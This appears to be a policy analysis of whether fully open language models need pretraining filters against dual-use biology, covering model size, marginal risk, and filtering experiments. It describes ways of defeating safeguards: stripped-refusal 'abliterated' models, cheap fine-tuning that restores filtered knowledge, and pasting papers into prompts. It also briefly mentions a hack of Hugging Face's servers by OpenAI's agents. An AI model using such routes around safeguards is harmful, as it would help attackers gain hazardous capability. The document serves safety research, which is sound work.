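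In both pairs, the number of parameters fell by almost nine tenths, but compute fell by only about half. Developers achieved most of this reduction in size by training a small model for much longer. They can't repeat this forever, because each further doubling of tokens takes twice as much compute and improves the model less, so it would be unwise to extrapolate a three-month halving time over years.

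A defender of the size argument can also object that these tests reward reasoning, while building a weapon takes factual knowledge, which a model needs parameters to store. There is good evidence for this, as small models are catching up in reasoning much faster than in recall. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, OLMo 2 32B scored 37.2 percent and the otherwise much stronger Olmo 3.1 Think 32B only 30.9 percent. Qwen 3.8 27B, a recent open-weight model, scored 90.5 percent on GPQA but answered only 15.6 percent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on GPQA, at 85.9 percent, but higher on AA-Omniscience, at 40.7 percent. Part of the AA-Omniscience gap arises because Qwen 3.8 often declines to answer when it is unsure, whereas Luna usually guesses.

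Small models can look things up, which makes this less reassuring. The K2 Team gave its 7B model a web search tool and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It answered 59.0 percent correctly, and the 375B model 72.8 percent. The 3.7B model fixed 65.6 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, which requires many steps of work with tools. It is no longer reasonable to expect models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to have even more trouble with tools and long tasks than gpt-oss had in 2025, at least on tasks that developers train for.

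Below 1 billion parameters, small size still seems to predict low hazard. K2-Horizon 0.9B was trained on more than 5 trillion tokens but scored 27.8 percent on GPQA, barely above chance. Its MMLU score of 44 percent is far higher than Pythia 12B's, but a model at this level is unlikely to help with a hard laboratory problem.

### OLMo's distance from the frontier

On GPQA, Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 58.1 percent, compared with a reported 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Corrected for blind guessing, these scores mean Olmo could answer about 44 percent of the questions and Astra about 95 percent. The comparison is loose because the models were released ten months apart and Ai2 labels its scores only "GPQA", whereas results for frontier models usually refer to the Diamond selection. Still, the 38-point difference is far too large for these details to explain. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*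 (2026) lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, among that month's releases.

In 2025, frontier developers began to treat their own models as possibly above the lower threshold. Olmo 3 is well behind those models in scientific reasoning, which supports premise 2, the claim that current models are below the threshold.

It is less helpful for premise 4, because size explains very little of the gap between Olmo 3 and stronger models. Qwen 3.8 27B has fewer parameters than Olmo 3 and scores 90.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at 91.1. K2-Horizon 32B, whose training data is public, scores 82.8. Olmo 3 is behind mainly because of how Ai2 trained it, and Ai2 can change that in its next model without adding parameters. However, GPQA can't show how far apart two models are once both score above 90, so a 27B model that matches a frontier model on this test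 may still be much less useful for real research problems.

### Forecasting the next fully open model

The news that Ai2 published between August and November 2026 did not include a new flagship Olmo. In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, so the next flagship may have many more than 32 billion parameters in total. Ai2 has also said that Olmo researchers are consulting scientific communities to make sure its next generations of models are useful to them. According to Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million in August 2025 to support fully open AI for science. A model that is better at helping biologists would presumably be better at some dual-use biology too.

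Compute is the easiest part to predict. If Ai2 trained another dense 32B model on 20 to 25 trillion tokens, it would use about 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion active parameters would use about half as much. Both would stay below the EU threshold.

General ability is less certain, but K2-Horizon is a useful reference point. The K2 Team published its data, code and the pipelines that made its synthetic text, so any project with enough GPUs can copy the training recipe. A new fully open 32B model would therefore probably score between 75 and 90 percent on GPQA Diamond. A score near Olmo 3's would be surprising unless the project had other priorities.

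Hazardous knowledge is even harder to predict. WMDP-Bio scores have tended to be close to MMLU scores, so K2-Horizon 7B might score around 80 percent and the 32B model around 85, about level with gpt-oss-120b. But this link rests on a handful of older models, and Olmo 3's medical scores show that it does not always hold. A range of 70 to 87 percent seems fair for the next 32B model. Nobody has the data to extrapolate real uplift. OpenAI found in its worst-case study that gpt-oss-120b was only slightly below the High threshold, so a model with equal knowledge and better reasoning could fall on either side of that threshold.

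Small trial runs only help a little in narrowing this down. The K2 Team compared several data mixes and predicted that the one that did best in 1.5B models would be the worst of three at 32B. Maths and instruction data help small models quickly, while web text helps more as models grow. The predicted gap was only about two points on average, but a project that looked for biological knowledge in a 1.5B pilot could be misled in the same way. A 7B pilot would be better. Ai2 already does roughly this, having developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B or smaller before applying it to the 32B model.

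The other half of premise 4, that a project will notice in time, depends on when the project tests. K2-Horizon 375B's GPQA score rose 14 points in the last three stages of mid-training, and a hazard test at the end of pretraining would have missed that rise. A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. During mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no sign of trouble in the training loss. A project that tested that checkpoint would have thought its model much weaker than it was.

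*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a project that tests its models instead of relying on their size. The team evaluates every release candidate by hand, in five languages, for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and does the same for a copy with its refusals removed. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons, also gets early access. The head of safety and security then recommends for or against release. This process supports premise 4 much more strongly than any parameter count does, but the tests come too late to change what the model was trained on.

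## Whether stronger open models already make filtering pointless

A fully open project could test its model as thoroughly as the Apertus team does, find that it contains hazardous knowledge about pathogens, and still decide against filtering the next one. It could argue that anyone who wants this knowledge can already download a stronger model. Groeneveld and colleagues defended OLMo's permissive licence on similar grounds in 2024. This marginal-risk argument is fairly strong for OLMo at the moment, but other companies could make it false even if Ai2 changes nothing, and it fails if every developer relies on it.

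### The argument, and how it differs from the size argument

For a new fully open model, the argument has four premises:

- A: People can download other open models that are stronger.
- B: At least one of those models has the hazardous knowledge that a filter would remove from this one, and people can easily get it out.
- C: Anyone who wanted the knowledge for a weapon could and would use that other model.
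- D: All of this stays true for as long as people use the new model.

Therefore, filtering the new model prevents no harm, and even a small cost is too much to pay for it.

This argument, unlike the size argument, depends on what other developers have released, so either can hold when the other fails. For example, K2-Horizon 375B is far too large for the size argument, but its developers could still point to other open models that are at least as strong.

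Better training methods make 32B models more capable, which weakens the argument that they are too small to be dangerous. Meanwhile, other developers' new releases strengthen the argument that one more unfiltered model adds little risk. A project that switches to whichever argument still holds will never find a reason to filter, so it should say in advance which one it relies on.

### The 2024 marginal-risk framework

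In 2024 NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used marginal risk as the basis for its report on open models, which President Biden's executive order on AI had required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be larger with open weights than with closed weights. It had to be larger than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's scope, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from those already released. Public commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, generally supported this approach. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the report no longer guides US policy, but developers still make the comparison it described.

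The framework gives only limited support to an unfiltered release. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with similar risks and benefits. It said the comparison with models already released matters most for policies that restrict the availability of weights. A hazard filter doesn't restrict availability, because anyone can still download the filtered model. NTIA also warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

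The 10-billion-parameter line is out of date. It puts SmolLM, the 7B OLMo models and all but the largest Pythia model in the baseline, so their risks don't count as marginal. That may have been reasonable in 2024, but K2-Horizon 7B, which is also below the line, now outscores Olmo 3.1 Think 32B on graduate-level science.

### How close open models are to the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle safe and dangerous biology questions, cites this estimate. Casper and colleagues cite a longer lag of 6 to 12 months. The four-month estimate concerns general ability, so the lag in biology could be different.

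The evidence on biology supports the same conclusion. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, also tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who led the team, says in an interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. She gives no scores, so "quite comparable" could cover a gap of several months. She stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. Someone would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and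 release the agent.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a much smaller comparison, in which a molecular biologist asked several models to research a harmless laboratory method and graded their reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 75, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 also scored 75 at a lower effort setting, so one question isn't enough to rank these models. The test does show that a biologist can get a good answer from an open model, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

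OLMo is much further behind. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B can answer about twice as many GPQA questions as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, after correcting both scores for blind guessing. So Premise A, that stronger open models are available, is clearly true for OLMo.

### Do the stronger models know the same things, and would attackers use them?

Safeguards are unlikely to keep people from the knowledge in stronger open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the common name for models whose refusals someone has removed. So an attacker may not need to remove the refusals himself.

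It is harder to show that a stronger model has the particular knowledge that a filter would remove from OLMo. General ability is only a rough guide to that knowledge, since Qwen 3.8 27B answers far more science questions correctly than Olmo 3 but recalls relatively few obscure facts. Olmo 3 was trained on millions of long academic papers, so it could have learned some laboratory details that Qwen lacks, although it would probably use them less well. Nobody seems to have compared the two on dual-use virology, and Paskov and colleagues' review suggests that the developers of the stronger models are unlikely to have run suitable tests either.

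Premise C assumes that attackers choose the most useful model available. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, even though open ones are easier to misuse. This is surely partly because companies can see what people do with closed models, whereas someone running an open model at home leaves no such record. But some criminals probably just use the tool they already know. A few people might therefore misuse OLMo even though they could download a better model, and a filter would hinder them a little.

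Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, the strongest open models don't yet give most of the help that filtering is meant to prevent, and filtering could still be useful if all the developers of those models did it.

### If the stronger developers filter, or stop releasing

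Premise D is a forecast about other companies, whose release policies can change quickly. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta released the Llama models with open weights, then kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, and now plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

Developers of stronger models are also starting to filter. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the non-profit supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data, and that these went directly into the design of several frontier models. Filtering is already common among open models that work on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes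 of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and that ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. The filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins but hardly affected its other predictions.

If every developer of a stronger open model began filtering tomorrow, the unfiltered models people have already downloaded would remain in circulation, and Ai2 could still point to them. But the best of those models would stay at its 2026 level while fully open models kept improving. K2-Horizon 375B is already within about 3 points of Qwen 3.8 27B on GPQA Diamond. Within a generation or two, an unfiltered fully open model could become the strongest downloadable source of this knowledge.

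### If only the small model fits on the attacker's hardware

Someone planning an attack might prefer a model that runs offline on his own computer, where no company can see his questions. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) describes a report in which the research group Crimson Flare warns that modified open models running locally could make sensitive knowledge easier to get. The report doesn't establish that an inexperienced person could build a working weapon with AI alone, since that would still take practical skill and equipment.

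Memory usually decides which models a computer can run. A model's weights take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

People often compress models to 4 bits per parameter for home use. SmolLM3 then needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory and a 32B OLMo model about 16, so both fit on a good laptop. K2-Horizon 375B needs about 188, because the computer normally has to hold all of its parameters even though only a few are active at a time. A 375B model therefore doesn't make a 32B model redundant for an attacker limited to a laptop.

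A model should be compared with others that fit on the same machine, and the marginal-risk argument mostly holds in that comparison. Qwen 3.8 27B needs less memory than Olmo 3 32B and is much stronger. Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026), another account of Crimson Flare's report, mentions the Qwen model as a popular open model. K2-Horizon 3.7B is slightly larger than SmolLM3 and scores 27 points higher on GPQA. Even these models may be too large for a phone, and those that do fit are probably too weak to help with a weapon, so the size argument applies there instead.

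Government restrictions could change this comparison. NTIA noted that large models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centres. If a government barred cloud companies from running certain large models, attackers would have more reason to use models they can run at home. An unfiltered 7B or 32B model would then matter more than it does now.

### If every developer points to every other

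Measuring marginal risk one release at a time can miss harm that several releases cause together. If five labs each released a model that could help a novice past the same obstacle in making a weapon, that help would be available to everyone. Yet each lab could truthfully say that its own release added nothing, because the other four models would provide the same help anyway. Each release would have zero marginal risk even if the five together led to a real attack.

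Developers already make such comparisons in a chain. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI supported the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with earlier open models, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* later used gpt-oss-120b as one of its comparison models. Wallace and colleagues warned that small gains can accumulate this way. If each release may exceed the previous best by 4 points on a hazard test, five releases can raise the level by 20 points, even though no developer decided that a 20-point rise was acceptable.

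The same reasoning would undermine the case for safeguards on closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that these safeguards offer little protection if capable open models that rarely refuse are freely available. People more often conclude from this that the open models need safeguards too, and few conclude that Anthropic should switch off its biological safeguards a few months after each release, once an open model has caught up.

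A common standard would be the obvious solution, because each lab would then know that its restraint wasn't wasted. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that no shared standards guide decisions to release open weights, so each developer relies on its own judgement. FAR.AI proposed a shared minimum for closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), after finding that attackers could break the safeguards of two of four leading models for less than $300 each. The proposal includes only defences that some developers already use. An equivalent for open weights would have to cover training data, since most of the other defences depend on controlling access to the model.

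### The July 2026 letter and its critics

More than 200 companies and organisations have signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that urges US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies.

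The argument that open models help defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, the only example the letter gives. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the hack of its servers by OpenAI's agents, because closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help. In biology, defenders can't distribute a fix as quickly. A model may help researchers design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

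The letter argues against prohibiting open weights and doesn't discuss hazard filtering, so a developer can support both the letter and filtering. EleutherAI signed it and also recommends removing concerning data as the first step towards a safer open model. Hugging Face and OpenAI signed too, but Ai2 is not on the list. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier.

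MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he objects that the US government's new voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out. He rejects the complaint that reviewing removable safeguards is pointless, replying that people can also remove safeguards from closed models and that this is no reason to omit the safeguards. His reply works better for filtering than for refusals, which anyone can strip from an open model within minutes.

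MacCarthy also wants governments to be able to ban open models that fail a review. Critics say that people abroad would download them anyway. He answers that most people get or run such models through platforms like Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which US law can reach. This is plausible for a model that needs a rack of servers, but much less so for a 3B model, which people can copy onto a memory stick and run without any of these companies.

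### What one project's restraint changes

If Ai2 filtered its next model and nobody else did, a competent attacker would lose almost nothing. He would use Qwen or Kimi, as he probably would have anyway. Even a filter that every current developer adopted might only delay attackers. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people can afford it.

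A common reply is that no safeguard has to work alone, but combining safeguards helps only if an attacker has to get past each of them. Screening at a DNA supplier affects everyone who orders there, whereas OLMo's filter affects only people who choose OLMo. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including safeguards for open models, screening of orders for biological materials, and faster outbreak response, but finds that several of them lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

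A fully open project has more influence over other developers than most companies of its size, because it publishes everything it does. If Ai2 built a good filter, a developer with a hundred times Ai2's budget could inspect the code, check what the filter removed, and apply it to its own corpus. Other developers also train on Ai2's data, so filtering the published corpus would make their models less hazardous by default. Neither effect is certain, and a larger company could ignore both the filter and the data. The marginal-risk argument omits these effects because it is only about whether an attacker could replace this one model with another.

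## What filtering achieves at these sizes, and what it costs

In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the effects of filtering by training the same 6.9-billion-parameter model with and without text on dangerous biology. Depending on the test format, the filter removed about half or nearly all of what the model would otherwise have known about the subject, with little damage elsewhere. This is evidence against the size argument's conclusion that filtering isn't worth doing, but an attacker who has the right text could probably restore much of the removed knowledge for less than $100 of computing.

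### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing data was web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. They chose this mix partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score, because filtering can't lower the score much if it is already low.

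Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed about 35 million pretraining documents (8.42 percent). The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the annealing data it kept blocklisted documents that a classifier rated harmless. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions (%) | Not guessable from the options (%) | Options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
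|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 43.20 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 34.68 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 33.87 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

After correction for blind guessing, filtering cuts the model's score from 37 percent to between 20 and 22 percent in the ordinary format, and from 15 percent to almost zero when the answer options are hidden. The second result is probably more accurate. Always picking the longest answer would earn a higher score on the full test than either filtered model gets, so some of the models' remaining points may come from test-taking skill.

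Nobody has run this experiment on an OLMo model. If a strong filter removed the same share of OLMo 2 7B's above-chance points, the model's score would fall from 67 to about 48 percent.

Filtering hardly changed scores on the general tests. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weakly filtered model has a higher average than the unfiltered one, mainly because it gained 7 points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers is unlikely to help with that, so the gain more likely reflects how much these scores vary between runs.

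The filter might also have lowered scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology and added the results to the annealing data, hoping to train false information into the filtered models as well as keep the real information out. Instead, this often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

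### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training models on the 24,453 WMDP papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In almost every comparison, the filtered models resisted this training better than models with circuit breaking, the strongest of the safeguards they applied after pretraining. They report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards of that kind.

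The effect of filtering, unlike that of circuit breaking, also lasted through training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

The resistance is small in absolute terms, because 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the models' training tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a later study that AISI also took part in, uses 10,000 steps as a rough figure for recovering the lost performance. It estimates that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 GPU, or $50. Stephen Casper, who co-led the Deep Ignorance experiments, had said in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".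 This overstates the protection against an attacker with $100 and the right papers.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing required won't stop anyone, since a person who can run 100 training steps can run a few thousand more. They expect collecting the text to be harder. Good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and material for a real weapon might be harder to collect than their proxy papers. This is plausible for a novice, who wouldn't know which papers matter. An expert could choose the papers but would have less need for a 7B model to explain them.

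### When the user supplies the text

Filtering is much less effective against a user who already has the relevant document. The filtered models did well on O'Brien and colleagues' questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract, much like the unfiltered model. A search tool could also supply the text.

The team replies that a person who can find the paper with a search tool could also read it, so the model adds little. This holds for questions that the abstract answers directly, like the ones the team used. It is less convincing if the user needs the model to combine five papers and work out why an experiment failed. But a model trained without virology might be bad at that even with all five papers in its context, and the team didn't test this.

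Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. But when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, none of its models resisted. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that open models need several layers of protection, including some outside the model, such as monitoring how people use and modify it. A fully open project can do little of that monitoring, and it usually publishes a base model without circuit breaking.

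### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data that a classifier had screened. At a "medium" size, which they don't specify, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent.

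Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction, because it counts only the points above the 25 percent that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33 percent.

By the same measure, the filters in Deep Ignorance achieved 42 to 46 percent in the ordinary format. The Anthropic result is less informative because the unfiltered model scored 19 points below the Deep Ignorance baseline (though on a wider range of subjects). That model was probably too small to reach a hazardous capability threshold even without a filter.

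The study is more useful on how to build a filter. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, did best, just ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to check what the small model had flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the weapons-question score of the model trained on its output. The team suspects this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A project should therefore judge a filter by training a model on its output, which costs far more than measuring the filter's accuracy on a labelled set.

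Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss on the harmless tests at their chosen setting. They didn't try to train the knowledge back in.

### Whether filtering does more in larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical text from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. This is close to a test of filtering on a SmolLM, because the largest model is about the size of the biggest SmolLM2 and the training text was FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face also used for the first SmolLM.

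In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, filtering out whole medical documents slowed the learning of medicine 30-fold, meaning the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing only the medical words and phrases within documents slowed learning more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns were smaller in smaller models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

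The likely reason is that a larger model learns more from the same hazardous text, so filtering out that text removes more knowledge. This partly supports the size argument. Rathi and Radford couldn't use their medical exam questions on models below 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for a filter to show any effect. For most of the Pythia and SmolLM sizes, a hazard filter would probably have removed knowledge the model barely had. The gain from filtering is measurable at 7 billion parameters and should be larger at 32 billion.

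No published experiment has tested that last step. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. So a 32B project can't assume that a filter tested at 7B will work at least as well.

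Evidence on durability is more mixed. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. It took 13 times as many after filtering that removed individual words and phrases and hid them from the model completely. O'Brien and colleagues got their more-than-tenfold advantage with document filtering, but they compared it with other safeguards and tested a different subject. The advantage evidently depends heavily on the method, so a project shouldn't quote the tenfold figure for its own filter.

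### Small biological models

Some small models have dangerous uses that much larger chat models lack. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids that have been hidden from it. Biologists use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Similar predictions about viral proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

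The protein study trained models of a standard design, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. It compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when a model ranks the mutations perfectly and 0 when its ranking is no better than chance. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed the average for other proteins. At 150 million parameters and below, filtering had no clear effect on this test.

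As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models also improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

The loss varied widely between viruses, and most of it came from the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018, even though the filter had removed all viral proteins. Developers who checked only the average might think they had suppressed a capability that was still almost intact for the virus they worried about most.

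Training on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the 3B model, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost $47 to $79. Training the model had taken about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent as much compute. The compute needed rose with model size, but the exact trend is uncertain because each configuration had only one training run.

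Models trained on DNA have a similar problem. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether filtering holds up against people who try to get around it. Scale AI, which took part in the work, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's inner layers and that common techniques can recover it. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering a niche scientific topic is less durable than filtering a whole field.

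Developers rarely add safeguards to biological AI models that aren't language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 1.4 percent of these models, compared with 95 percent of frontier language models.

These cases refute the general claim that small models are safe. A 3B model can be valuable for work on viruses if its developers devote all of its capacity to proteins. But the cases don't show that SmolLM3, which is the same size, is dangerous. A protein model gives no instructions, so its user has to be a trained biologist who knows what to ask and can test the answer in a laboratory. The lower thresholds for language models concern people with only basic training, who would get little from a protein model.

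The $80 figure may not apply to text models either. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so both the developer removing viral proteins and the attacker restoring them can find the right data almost automatically. An attacker on a text model has to pick out useful papers, which probably makes the attack more expensive. But text models are harder to protect in one way, because a user can paste a missing paper into the prompt and can't do the same with the ESM-2 models. The protein study measured prediction, so it doesn't show how much a filter lowers the risk of an actual attack.

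### What the computing would cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their two-stage filter on all the data took 0.83 percent as many operations as training the model. That makes filtering sound almost free, but the GPU bill is higher. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 GPUs:

1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 GPU-hours.

Filtering added 18 percent to the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours needed to train one model. It added a much smaller percentage to the number of operations because, by the team's numbers, the GPUs averaged at most 25 trillion operations a second while filtering, compared with 558 trillion during training. Better engineering could probably close much of that gap.

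For a larger corpus, a simple estimate assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The filter used 2,880 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, or 5.2 per billion. The 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would then need ten times as much:

| Text to filter | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Cost at $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 0.55 trillion tokens | 2,880 | $5,760 | $11,520 |
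| Olmo 3 pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 28,800 | $57,600 | $115,200 |
| A pool of 10 trillion tokens | 52,400 | $105,000 | $209,000 |

The last row covers the larger pool of text that Ai2 published alongside the Olmo 3 mix. That pool would need filtering too, and the 10 trillion figure for its size is illustrative.

At $2 per GPU-hour, filtering the Olmo 3 mix would add about 2 percent to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for the 32B model. The cost could be higher, because Olmo 3's corpus includes millions of long academic papers and the filter would send more of them to the classifier. It could be much lower if Ai2 ran the classifier efficiently. Neither estimate includes staff time, which may well cost more than the GPUs.

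Filtering adds proportionally more compute for small models, because the compute it needs depends on the number of tokens, while training compute depends on tokens times parameters. The same filter that added 18 percent at 6.9 billion parameters would add about 40 percent at 3 billion. For the smallest SmolLM2 model, with 135 million parameters, filtering would take around nine times as much GPU time as training. A project that trains several sizes on one corpus has to filter it only once, but a group that trains a single tiny model has a fair reason to object to the extra compute, especially as the filter would remove so little.

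Checking that the filter works adds to the cost. Training two 6.9B models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would cost about $63,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, more than filtering the Olmo 3 mix. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Later projects can spend less because the team published its code and models.

### Lost biology and missed documents

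The blocklist catches far more harmless text than hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to review about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it classified about 8,500 as worrying. If that sample is typical, the strong filter removed nearly eight harmless documents for every worrying one. The blocked terms include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so a page about vaccine research could easily contain two of them.

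Counting documents probably understates the loss, because long documents have more chances to contain two blocked terms. The classifier used 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations on the flagged pretraining documents. If it needed two operations per token for each of its 395 million parameters, those documents held about 88 billion tokens, roughly a sixth of the pretraining text.

Chen and colleagues found that making their filter stricter first hurt performance in benign chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology when they removed medicine. Such losses matter to Ai2, which wants its next models to be useful to scientists. Broad tests like MMLU contain too little specialist biology to show what a virologist or a vaccine researcher would lose.

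A narrower filter would reduce the damage. O'Brien and colleagues also built a filter with a more lenient classifier, which removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, close to the share that the reviewing model would have labeled worrying. They released a model trained on data filtered this way but left it out of their main tests. This version may suit a science-minded project best, so its WMDP-Bio score is worth measuring.

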